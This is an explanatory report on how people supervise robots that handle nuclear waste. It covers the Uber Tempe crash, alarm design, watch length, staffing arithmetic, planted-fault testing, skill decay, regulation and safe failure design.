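On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A woman sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, published its report in 2019.

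The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, but its software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
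| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger but delays its response for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for nonexistent dangers. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision at the end of that second, the software would only sound the alert and slow the car gently. Because Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to be off while Uber's software was driving, the design relied on the operator when she had the least time to react.

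The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. Her last long glance down began about six seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would need nearly 60 metres to stop, so she would have to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the car reached her. The operator was looking down at that moment, and when she looked up two seconds later, she could no longer stop in time.

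The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had assessed the risks poorly and had no adequate means of countering automation complacency. In late 2017 it went from two people in each car to one. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, and the video would have shown her watching her phone, but managers rarely looked at the recordings and had no routine for checking them. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests.

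A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Operators at a nuclear site who heard about this might reasonably prefer to keep control of the arm themselves if they expected to be blamed for whatever it did.

A robot arm in a hot cell usually moves much more slowly than a car, and it can often stop without making things worse. Its supervisor might have minutes to catch a sorting error, but if a can slipped, the supervisor would have no more time than the Tempe operator had. The management failures would apply more directly. If a site went from two supervisors to one after months without an incident, and nobody reviewed the video it recorded, it would have little chance of learning that the remaining supervisor had stopped watching.

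## Designing the monitoring task and deciding how many people it needs

A site that plans to supervise handling robots has to decide how many people it needs, how to check on them, which decisions they make, when the robot signals for help, what sets off an alarm and how long a watch lasts. There is little direct evidence on any of these choices for hazardous material, so the case for each rests mostly on evidence from drones, air traffic control and refineries, and on arithmetic.

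### Which decisions stay with the person

In the plutonium-container experiment, people recovered faster from failures when they had stayed partly involved in the job. A supervisor who makes some of the decisions has to think about what the robot will do next, which helps if she has to take over. But decisions take time. If a robot picks up an item every 30 seconds and she needs 10 seconds to approve each pick, one robot takes a third of her time and three take all of it. If she approves only the one pick in ten where the software is unsure of the waste category, each robot takes about 3% of her time.

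Prompting people too often can also worsen their performance. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates at which software prompted people to consider a new plan for a group of simulated vehicles. Frequent replanning could cause high workload, which worsened overall performance. In a later experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, people could change the rate. Most did, and they favoured particular intervals whatever rate they started with.

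Letting supervisors choose how often the robot consults them may prevent overload. However, a supervisor on a quiet night shift might choose the lowest rate possible, leaving her little reason to follow the job. A site could let supervisors adjust the rate within limits.

It makes sense to require the supervisor's approval only for steps that are hard to reverse, such as starting a cut or closing a container. If the robot moves an empty gripper to the wrong place, it can usually move it back.

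### How the robot signals doubt

Software that identifies waste can also estimate how likely it is to be right, and engineers can set the robot to refer items to a supervisor when that estimate falls below a chosen level. In an invented example, a robot sorts 1,000 items and gets 20 wrong. It refers the 50 items with the lowest estimates, which include 15 of the errors. The supervisor can therefore correct three-quarters of the errors by checking 5% of the items.

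The other five errors are among the 950 items the robot sorted without asking. She has little reason to check those items, because the robot's requests are all about other ones. The site could also send her a random sample of the confident decisions. A sample of 50 would include an error only about 23% of the time, so it would do little to catch errors. But after 20 such batches she would have found about five, and the site could then estimate how often the robot is confidently wrong.

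Neither method works if the radiation detector is faulty and she relies on the same reading. A site would need a different instrument for some checks, such as a separate scan of each full container.

Requests for help should also give a reason. Researchers who reviewed drone experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in Nuclear Engineering International that people understood automation better when they could see how it worked. A supervisor who sees only "assistance required" has to search several cameras for a problem that "grip force falling on the left finger" would have located for her. The detail takes longer to read, so it suits a robot that has stopped better than one that is about to drop something.

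### Which events deserve an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the supervisor believes it and can act on it. The same researchers visited an oil refinery where each alarm had to give unique information and require an action the operator could take. An alarm counted as critical only if someone had to act immediately. Staff estimated that they received two critical alarms per shift across the refinery's nine processes.

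By that standard, an alarm should sound when a can is slipping and the supervisor is able to stop the arm, but not when a bin is full and the robot will replace it by itself. The refinery's experience shows that a complex plant can run with few critical alarms, but not how many faults occurred without one.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose the robot's grip slips once in every 1,000 grips, and a sensor detects 99% of slips but also goes off on 1% of secure grips. In 10,000 grips, it will detect about 10 slips and give about 100 false alarms. A supervisor who learns that ten alarms in eleven are false may start to ignore them, as staff did at THORP.

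Engineers could make the sensor less sensitive, but it would then miss more slips. If the arm can pause safely, it would be better to have it pause automatically whenever the sensor goes off, so the supervisor can check the grip without hurrying. Each false alarm would then mean some lost production.

Too many messages can overwhelm even a highly motivated operator. *Lessons learned*, by Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, reviews a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised a team of robots searching underground. In some cases the robots reported possible finds 13 times a minute, and the operator might have to judge these reports while steering a stuck robot by hand. One team passed some decisions to an automated co-pilot, which reduced interruptions but gave the operator another automated system to trust.

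### How long a watch should last

Mackworth's watchers became less reliable after half an hour, the Florida students after about 45 minutes, and Hart's participants paid less and less attention over three hours. These differences make it hard to justify a single limit on how long robot supervisors should watch continuously. Half an hour to an hour is a cautious starting point, which a site could adjust after measuring how many faults its supervisors miss.

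Very short breaks may not help much. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students rested for 8, 15, 22 or 30 seconds between spells of work lasting 75 seconds to four minutes. They made errors on 33% to 35% of the aircraft, and the length of the break made no significant difference.

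The experiment compared frequent short breaks with less frequent longer ones, and students were busy about 90% of the time in every condition, so it does not show that breaks are useless. It also did not test breaks like ten minutes away from the screen after an hour of watching, because no session lasted more than 20 minutes.

Shorter watches also mean more handovers. If each incoming supervisor needs five minutes alongside the outgoing one to get familiar with the job, half-hour watches require 17% more staff time and two-hour watches require 4% more.

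Continuous operation makes the choice expensive. Staffing one seat day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If each person watches for only half of their shift, the site needs nearly ten. They could spend the other half on useful work such as maintenance or steering another arm, which would probably refresh them more than sitting in an empty room.

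### How many robots one person should have

Suppose each robot works in its own cell and needs 3 minutes of attention in every 15, as in the earlier fan-out example. Five cells would take all of the supervisor's time, and three would take 60% of it.

The table extends the earlier queueing calculation, in which calls come at random and sometimes clash, to smaller numbers of cells.

| Cells | Attention needed if calls never clash | Time she is busy with random calls | Chance that a call finds her busy | Average wait for her attention |
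|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% | None |
| 2 | 40% | 38% | 20% | 0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 38% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 69% | 55% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 69% | 3.7 minutes |

The supervisor is less busy when calls arrive at random because a cell that is waiting for her does not generate new work. Managers will also notice that, even with the waiting, five cells run for about 46% more hours in total than three do, with the same number of supervisors. If a stopped robot is always safe, the case for five is quite strong.

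The case is weaker when she must also look for errors the robot has not reported, or when a takeover occupies her for a long time. Suppose a site has 12 cells and four supervisors, each responsible for three. If one spends 40 minutes freeing a can, two colleagues can each take one of her other cells, which raises their load from 60% to 80%. With three supervisors responsible for four cells each, the other two would have to take over three cells between them. At least one of them would then have six cells, needing 120% of her time, unless the site stopped some of the cells.

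The refinery and a remote intensive-care centre that the NRC's researchers visited both relied on this kind of flexibility. The refinery brought in extra staff for start-ups, shutdowns and major disturbances. At the intensive-care centre, one nurse normally watched 30 patients, but colleagues could take over her less critical patients when she had to deal with an emergency.

### How firm is the 70% ceiling?

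Designers often try to keep operators busy no more than about 70% of the time. By that rule, the supervisor in this example should have three cells, because four would keep them busy 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues cite three earlier studies in support of the limit. In 1978, Schmidt found that delays in simulated air traffic control increased rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. Cummings and Guerlain reported in 2007 that people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70%, and a 2010 study of drone operators by Cummings and others found a similar effect.

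Three studies point to roughly the same figure, which gives it some weight, but two of them share an author and none involved robots handling material. Schmidt also used a queueing model, so his result may partly reflect how queues behave rather than how much work a person can manage.

In an example from *PRODUCTION SYSTEMS AND OPERATIONS MANAGEMENT*, teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, a crew takes 7.5 minutes on average to clean a tank and is busy 75% of the time. Each tank spends 30 minutes at the cleaning station, mostly waiting. By the same formula, it would spend about 19 minutes there if the crew were 60% busy, 25 minutes at 70%, 38 minutes at 80% and 75 minutes at 90%. Delays grow faster as the crew gets busier, but there is no sudden jump at 70%. The right limit on how busy the crew should be depends on how long the work can safely wait.

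Lee and colleagues' own experiment did not find a threshold either. Errors rose in a straight line as students became busier, from about 32% when they were busy 60% of the time to 34% at 80%. This is weak evidence against a threshold, because the researchers calculated how busy students were from the start of each break, so the busiest moments were also the furthest from a rest, and because every student was busy about 90% of the time overall.

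Other research supports leaving a margin, though not specifically 30%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time to a fan-out model. The predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%, mainly because people needed time to regain awareness of the situation. Even when the automation was designed to need people only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. A reduction of about 36% would bring five cells down to about three.

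People also can't be relied on to limit their own workload. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which 16 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a building. They scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot left inside when time ran out. The average score was highest with four to six robots. With eight, they could have left some unused, but only three people did.

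The best number depended heavily on that scoring rule. People collected the most objects with about six robots, but lost more robots every time the team grew. If the rule had deducted 20 points instead of one for each lost robot, smaller teams would have scored better. A site that chooses the number of cells by counting containers processed per shift could likewise choose too many, since a single spill may cost more than months of extra production would earn.

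A site should not keep adding cells just because a supervisor's workload is below the ceiling. If engineers improve the robots so that each needs 3 minutes of attention in every 63, a supervisor could have 14 cells and still be only 67% busy. That percentage does not measure the demand of remembering what is happening in all 14. No standards exist for calculating operators' workload effectively, according to the International Society of Automation's article *four pillars operator performance*. A site would therefore do better to treat 60% to 70% as a first estimate and test it with its own staff.

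### Checking detection with planted faults

A site can plant errors to test how well supervisors detect them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. A waste plant could do it without misplacing any real waste. Software could show a supervisor a recorded image of an intermediate-level item going into the low-level bin, then log whether she stops the robot.

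A small test gives only a rough estimate of a supervisor's detection rate. If she catches 18 of 20 planted faults, her measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so she might miss almost no faults or nearly one in three. If she catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%, but at one planted fault per shift, that test would take her 100 shifts.

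If one supervisor catches 18 out of 20 and another catches 15, the difference could easily be luck, so managers should be slow to compare individuals. Pooling everyone's results gives a usable figure for the site sooner, although a good average can hide one person who misses a lot.

People probably watch differently when they know about the tests. In the earlier signal-detection example, one item in 100 was wrong, and a supervisor who considered misses and false alarms equally bad did best with a criterion of about 3.0, at which she would catch about 60% of errors. If the site planted enough faults to make five items in 100 wrong, her best criterion would fall to about 2.5, and she would catch about 78% without getting better at telling errors from correct picks.

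This change would be welcome because she would also catch more real errors, but the 78% would apply only while the tests continued at that rate. A site that stopped after a month of intensive testing could not assume that its supervisors still caught 78%. Testing at a low, steady rate would take longer but give more representative results.

When a site plants faults, a supervisor who sees something alarming may assume it is a test and respond casually, so the software should reveal a test only after she has acted. It should also withdraw tests during a takeover. Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures applies if planted faults make supervisors think the robot is worse than it is. The site can reduce this risk by telling them afterwards which faults were planted.

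Tests based on recorded images can't show whether the supervisor would notice a faulty camera or detector, and she may learn to recognise the recordings. As an independent check, the site could compare the test results with errors found later, when someone scans or opens a container.

### Giving work back when attention drops

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the job. One version returns tasks to the operator when she seems inattentive, in the hope that having something to do will restore her attention.

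Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tried this with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, 2019). Each controller supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic around Munich airport. In one, automation handled nearly everything throughout. In the other, software chose high or low automation every five minutes, based on how vigilant the controller had seemed from brain activity measured by scalp electrodes. At the low level, controllers themselves had to resolve conflicts between aircraft and answer questions about the traffic.

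The vigilance score fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes with fixed automation, compared with 21.4% with adaptive automation. The software classed controllers as having low vigilance 60% of the time with fixed automation and 39% of the time with adaptive automation.

These are large differences, but it is unclear what the score measures. To calibrate it, the researchers had each controller do a 15-minute task, treated the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low, and trained the software to tell the two periods apart. During the first five minutes, they also asked two questions about the traffic. The software may therefore detect brain activity typical of someone who has just started or is answering questions. Low automation also included such questions, which could have raised the score without making controllers any better at noticing danger.

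The experiment did not measure how well controllers did the job. They looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation, but the low level of automation also highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for some time. Better highlighting might have had the same effect without electrodes. The changes in reported workload and mind-wandering were not significant.

Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a version that switched at random times. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether measuring brain activity helped or whether any interruption would have worked as well. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field, which is another reason to have an independent group repeat the study.

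Eye movements may be more practical than electrodes. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Gartenberg, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) used them to predict when a person supervising drones was about to miss a hazard, and then alerted the person. The alerts halved the damage the drones took without them. A comparison with alerts given at other times would have shown how much the prediction mattered.

When a robot handles hazardous material, the kind of work it hands back to the supervisor matters a great deal. Giving an inattentive supervisor control of an arm holding a can would be dangerous, but asking her to classify the next item while the arm waits would get her involved at little risk. A site could do this on a timetable, without measuring attention, and plant faults to see whether it helps.

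### When several people share the robots

In theory, supervisors can respond faster by sharing cells. Two supervisors with three cells each keep a cell waiting for 1.4 minutes on average. If they share all six and whoever is free answers the next call, the same queueing calculation gives an average wait of 0.6 minutes, assuming that someone always answers.

People may not share supervision of robots effectively. In the drone experiments reviewed for the NRC, teams performed better when each vehicle belonged to a particular person. Operators neglected some shared vehicles, possibly because each thought the other was responsible. The reviewers suggest another explanation, that operators hadn't clearly agreed who would do what. Either problem would be worse with silent errors than with calls for help, because an unanswered call stays on the screen, whereas neither supervisor would know that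 the other had also missed a misplaced item.

The site could keep much of the benefit by giving every cell a named supervisor and passing a call to her colleague if she does not answer within, say, 30 seconds. The display should show who has accepted the call. When a supervisor leaves for a break, she should hand over each cell by name and her colleague should confirm.

Working in pairs can reduce workload, but a pair may not get much more done than one person. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, asked 48 novices to run simulated bomb-disposal robots, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. In the harder version, with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone and reported 27% less time pressure. But a pair found about 30 mines, compared with 28 for one person, partly because the remaining mines were harder to find.

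Pairs found more mines when one partner handled most of the mine-clearing robots (r = 0.89). There were only eight pairs, and they chose their own roles, so better teams may simply have been quicker to divide the work. The result still fits the drone evidence in favour of clear responsibilities.

Whetten and colleagues then simulated what operators could do with spare time. Robots performed best overall when operators had about half of their time free. This result depends on the assumption that extra attention always improves a robot's work until the work reaches a maximum. But Hart suspected that his participants' extra interventions made their vehicles worse at tracking, so the 50% figure is no basis for a staffing rule.

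Supervisors who share cells should probably sit together. In a study by Kenan and colleagues, pairs with a shared display took about 20% longer when they were in different rooms than when they were in the same room. But each person in that study was steering one robot, and supervisors who mostly watch may distract each other. A second supervisor is not an independent check if both rely on the same camera picture and detector reading.

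### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules limits how many robots one person may supervise. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge a site's safety case. Under these principles, the site should justify how it divides safety actions between people and equipment, analyse the tasks that matter for safety and have enough competent staff. A company that wanted to give each supervisor five cells at Oldbury would have to justify that number itself.

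The NRC's review model, NUREG-0711, describes the process in more detail. Its 2012 revision has 12 elements, including dividing functions between people and machines, analysing tasks, setting staffing levels, testing the finished design with operators and monitoring their performance once the plant is running. NRC staff use it mainly to review control rooms at nuclear power plants. It does not bind a British waste site, but it gives a sensible order of work, in which staffing follows from the task analysis and tests with real crews come before operation.

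The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines, such as a robot that drives itself around a building. These machines must let a remote supervisor see accurately what they are doing and must warn her of dangerous situations that need her intervention. The supervisory function may let her start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but not operate it for the rest of the job.

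These provisions would not cover a fixed arm in a hot cell. The regulation also excludes machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. The regulation is therefore more likely to cover a robot at a chemical plant in the EU than one handling plutonium.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the research on attention. It requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, override them and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

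These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A waste-sorting robot might qualify if its AI served as a safety component, but not simply because the waste is dangerous. British sites fall outside the Act, although a supplier that also sells in the EU may design one product for both markets.

A site could satisfy some of these requirements on paper with a stop button and a warning about automation bias. But it would have to plant faults or check the containers later to find out whether a supervisor six hours into a shift still notices an intermediate-level item in the low-level bin.

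## Keeping manual skill and limiting the need for it

A supervisor who notices a fault may have to fix it by steering the arm herself, but she gets few chances to practise if the robot is reliable. Suppose a plant runs for 4,000 hours a year and its robot needs a manual takeover every 2,000 hours, or twice a year. If eight operators share the takeovers equally, each handles one about every four years. If the robot improves and needs a takeover only every 10,000 hours, each operator handles one about every twenty years.

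Some operators will get even less practice than that. If takeovers come at random, about 29% of operators with the first robot will go five years without one. With the better robot, 78% will, and about one in five would go through a 30-year career without one.

The better robot is still safer unless its operators become much worse at taking over. If practised operators mishandle 5% of takeovers, the first robot leads to a mishandled takeover about every ten years. Operators of the better robot would have to mishandle 25% to match that rate. That might happen after years without practice, but nobody has measured the effect in remote handling.

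The site could give all the takeovers to two specialists. Each would then handle one a year with the first robot, but only one every five years with the better robot. Even a site that concentrates the work this much will have to arrange practice.

### Which refreshers work

In *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank tested four kinds of refresher in two experiments, each with 68 people who had learned to start up a simulated process plant. In one experiment, people who practised the start-up or had to demonstrate it kept their skill, though the demonstration caused a higher mental workload. In the other, people who rehearsed the steps mentally or took a test on the procedure kept their knowledge but lost some skill. A site that relies on written tests could therefore pass an operator who knows every step of a takeover but can no longer carry it out.

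In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three refreshers as part of a larger set of experiments with 240 engineering students. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes. A week later, one group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another tried it once, after being told that a town's water supply depended on it. A third did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors, and the rest had no refresher. In the third week, everyone tried to start the plant without help.

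| Share of possible mistakes made in week 3 | Practice | Single test | Exercises | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on a temperature reading | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two procedures at the same time | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

The students who practised made the fewest mistakes in all three versions, perhaps partly because they started the plant four times and the test group started it once. Frank and Kluge suggest that the test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. But they describe each refresher as taking about 30 minutes, so the case for practice looks stronger.

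The version with the temperature reading is most like a takeover, because the operator has to check the state of the plant before choosing what to do. The exercises helped little there. Everyone in that group had produced at least 100 litres of purified gas after training, but nobody produced more than 12 litres in week 3. They had only four minutes, so an operator with a safely parked arm and time to think might benefit more from such exercises.

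Without a refresher, the students' average output in week 3 was 5% to 25% of its level after training, depending on the version. These figures exaggerate the loss, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts after training with the first attempt in week 3. But an operator taking over from a robot may get only one attempt.

These students were beginners, and Frank and Kluge say their results do not extend to gaps of months or years. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies of complex skills and found an average gap of about 17 weeks in the experiments. Even this wider evidence is therefore of little use for judging an operator who has not taken over for four years.

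The best type of refresher may also depend on the person's experience. Klostermann told Ruhr University Bochum (2022) that watching a video can help people recall a skill, but that less experienced employees gain more from practical exercises than from going over the material mentally. A former teleoperator might manage with some video refreshers, while a recruit who has only supervised needs practice at the controls.

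### Training for robots that switch modes

Variable autonomy lets the operator steer for part of each job, which might provide practice as part of the work. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, studied 20 people who drove a simulated rescue robot through five identical missions. They could steer it with a joystick or click on a destination and let it drive itself. For half of the participants, the software could also switch between these modes.

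Participants let the robot drive itself for most of each mission. Judging by the first and last missions, they steered for about five of the 24 minutes that the five missions took. All the collisions happened while someone was steering. Participants may have taken control at the hardest moments, so this does not prove that people drive worse than the software. But an operator could use such a robot every day and still get little practice at steering, the part of the job where the collisions happen.

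Before the missions, every participant had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, while dealing with a distracting task and a noisy sensor. This took 20 to 25 minutes. Participants still got faster during the missions, from about 291 seconds on the first to 281 on the fifth. An experienced member of the research team took about 272 seconds, so after about 75 minutes participants had closed only a little over half of the gap, although one expert's times are a rough benchmark.

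Chiou and colleagues recommend standardised training and expect operators to need more of it for a robot arm than for a wheeled robot, because an arm can move in more ways. Requiring operators to reach a set standard is safer than requiring a set number of hours, because people learn at different speeds. A site should test steering separately from supervision and record how long each operator spends steering. Their experiment measured learning, so it does not show how soon people need to practise again.

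### What aviation regulators advise

In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encourages airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand during ordinary flights when conditions permit, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The FAA says the captain should decide case by case, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

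The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) says each pilot is responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually, and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities to practise. Neither this guidance nor the recommendations in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator EASA, are legally binding.

Under American rules described in *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight if they carry no passengers, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments. Regulators drew on the 1971 experiment that found mental skills fade faster than hand control. A nuclear site could likewise require more frequent practice in diagnosing faults than in moving the arm.

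Six months between practice sessions is probably too long for takeovers that need precision, since people tend to lose about half of their gains in accuracy in roughly that time. A session every three months is a reasonable first guess, which the site could adjust based on how well operators perform on their first, unannounced attempt.

The FAA requires pilots to practice flying by hand after airspeed readings become unreliable. For robot operators, the equivalent would be taking manual control with a faulty camera or radiation detector. Sites should vary the fault, because practicing a few familiar failures did not seem to help the 747 pilots with unfamiliar ones. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* also suggests training pilots to assess their own skills. If operators predicted their results before each test, managers could see who was overconfident.

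Pilots also get less practice when more people share the work. In another alert, the FAA warns that larger crews may leave some pilots with few chances to fly by hand, and says airlines should make sure every pilot gets them. A site with eight operators should therefore keep a practice record for each person, because the team's total could look adequate even if one operator had done no practice.

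### Practising on real material

Operators could practise by doing some of the robot's work themselves, using the real arm with its worn joints and poor camera views. The plant would still get some work done. If each of the eight operators did this for an hour a month, practice would take 96 of the plant's 4,000 hours a year, or 2.4%.

The extra radiation dose depends on the equipment. An operator steering an arm from behind a hot cell's shielding gets little or no extra dose, while someone reaching into a glovebox could tear a glove. In either case, an operator who is out of practice may drop something the robot would have handled safely, and others may have to clean it up.

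Suppose each operator has one session every three months, for a total of 32 a year, and each session on real material has a one-in-500 chance of causing a spill. Practice would then cause a spill about every 16 years. Suppose practice also reduces the share of takeovers that end in a spill from 20% to 10%. With the first robot, which needs two takeovers a year, practice would prevent a spill every five years, so it would be worthwhile. With the better robot, it would prevent a spill only every 25 years, so it would cause more spills than it prevented.

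Practice on real material can therefore become harder to justify as the robot improves, even though operators need practice more. The site could reduce the risk by having operators practise on mildly contaminated scrap instead of an open container of powder. ACT ARC, an advisory committee to the FAA, recommends formally assessing the risks of practising manual flying on ordinary flights. A nuclear site could do the same for practice on real material.

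A mock-up with clean scrap and empty cans removes most of this risk. It also lets instructors stage failures that nobody would cause deliberately with real material, such as a gripper seizing around a can. The mock-up needs the same controls and camera positions as the cell to be useful, and instructors should sometimes add a sticking joint or a dirty lens.

Simulators are cheaper to reset after a crash and can reproduce many faults, but they may not reproduce the feel of a jammed part well, so they are probably better suited to practising navigation, diagnosis and the order of steps. New European aviation rules similarly let training organisations choose the simulation device that suits each training objective, according to Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe in Decades'*.

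There is also some evidence for virtual-reality refresher training in the chemical industry, which has no standard for such training. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a virtual-reality refresher led to fewer errors and faster responses in emergency scenarios. The 24 participants were trainee technicians, so the study does not show whether the refresher would restore an experienced operator's skills after years of monitoring.

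### The immersive facility in West Cumbria

*Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (World Nuclear News, August 2026) reports the opening of a 360-degree visual environment at RAICo's building in Whitehaven, West Cumbria. Up to ten people can stand inside a digital version of a nuclear facility, walk a route before anyone enters the real area, and watch live pictures from robots on site. AtkinsRéalis, the engineering company that developed it with Sellafield Ltd and Igloo Vision, describes it as a tool for planning, training and decision-making.

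According to the article, the time workers spend in hazardous environments is expected to fall by up to 40%, but this forecast doesn't cover skill. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone has tested whether training at the facility helps people stay able to take over from a robot. If the facility shifts more work to robots, operators could get less hands-on practice.

It might still be a good place to practise diagnosis. Instructors could show a team a stopped robot and conflicting sensor readings, then ask what had happened and which camera to check. Operators could practise the movements in the same building, which has gloveboxes and water tanks that mirror those at Sellafield. To find out whether the immersive sessions preserve skill, RAICo could give them to half of a group of operators, then test the whole group several months later on a staged takeover with a real robotic arm.

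### Making failures safe without steering

A site can also design the robot and the cell so that fewer failures require a takeover. The simplest measure is a stop that leaves the arm and its load in a stable position. If the controller cuts the power, an arm without brakes may sag or fall, so its joints need spring-applied brakes that engage when the power goes off. A controlled stop, in which the motors slow the arm first, swings the load less but relies on working software. A cautious designer would provide both, with the brakes as a backup.

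A gripper that needs power to stay closed may drop its can in a power cut, whereas one that is held closed by springs and needs power to open will keep hold of it. But if the robot fails while holding a can, someone will have to remove the can, so the gripper also needs a mechanical release that another tool can reach.

Containment limits the damage when a grip fails. The robot can carry cans low, over a tray with raised edges, and have only one open at a time. If the cell's ventilation has a power supply separate from the robot's, it can keep running when the robot fails. Staff may then be able to leave a dropped can where it is while they work out how to retrieve it.

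Remote recovery tools can replace a difficult manual skill with an easier one. Pulling a failed mobile robot to the door with a winch takes much less skill than driving it through rubble. A fixed arm could have lifting points for a crane, or joints that a second manipulator can turn with a tool. Operators would still need to practise attaching the hook, and the site would need to check that the recovery equipment does not depend on the part that has failed.

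Robots may also be able to recover by themselves. Chiou and colleagues point out that a robot with enough authority could return to base after losing contact with its operator. That would be useful for an inspection robot, but one carrying an open container might spread contamination along the route. That robot should probably put the container down and wait.

### Hazards that wait and hazards that get worse

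How much a safe stop helps depends on what happens while the robot is stationary. A sealed can on a tray or a piece of scrap in a parked gripper may be no more dangerous the next day. But a can slipping from its slot may fall within seconds, and a leak keeps spreading until someone closes a valve. Some wet metal waste gives off hydrogen as it corrodes, so it can become more dangerous if the ventilation has also stopped.

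Klostermann and colleagues describe an extreme case at a chemical plant during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Operators could not keep flammable material below the temperature at which its decomposition speeds itself up, so it decomposed and caught fire, endangering people within about a mile and a half. Stopping a robot would not have made safe this material, which needed continuous cooling. The same applies to any hazard that is stable only while other equipment keeps running.

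Operators may also wrongly believe they have made something safe. Klostermann and colleagues describe another case, in which operators at an acid plant were isolating equipment for infrequent maintenance but closed only one valve. The valve leaked, and nobody noticed the signs of the leak in the control system until flammable liquid had collected and caught fire. A site should therefore give operators a separate way to confirm that a stopped robot and its load are stable, such as a second camera or a radiation monitor in the cell.

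For each kind of failure, the site can estimate how long it can safely wait before fixing the problem and compare that with how long help takes to arrive. If a stuck can is safe for a week and a specialist could arrive the next day, the supervisor on shift only has to stop the robot and confirm that the can is stable. If the situation becomes dangerous within 20 minutes, every shift needs someone who can deal with it.

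A long wait also lets people practise after the failure. Staff could rebuild the scene in a mock-up and let the specialist rehearse until she succeeds reliably. Relearning is usually quick, so someone who has not steered a robot for a year might be ready within a day or two. A site might therefore need less routine practice for failures that can wait, as long as it keeps the mock-up and someone who can teach the skill.

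### Could a site let the skill go?

If robots eventually handle material better than people do, managers may question whether to keep training people to do it. Training takes time, and practice on real material adds risk. A person who can take over may also intervene when the robot is working properly.

A robot that performs better than people on average may still need a person to take over. It might drop far fewer cans than people do and still fail on one that a person would find easy, for instance because a loose label interferes with its camera. The site needs to know what happens after such a failure, and whether the site can make the situation safe without someone steering the arm.

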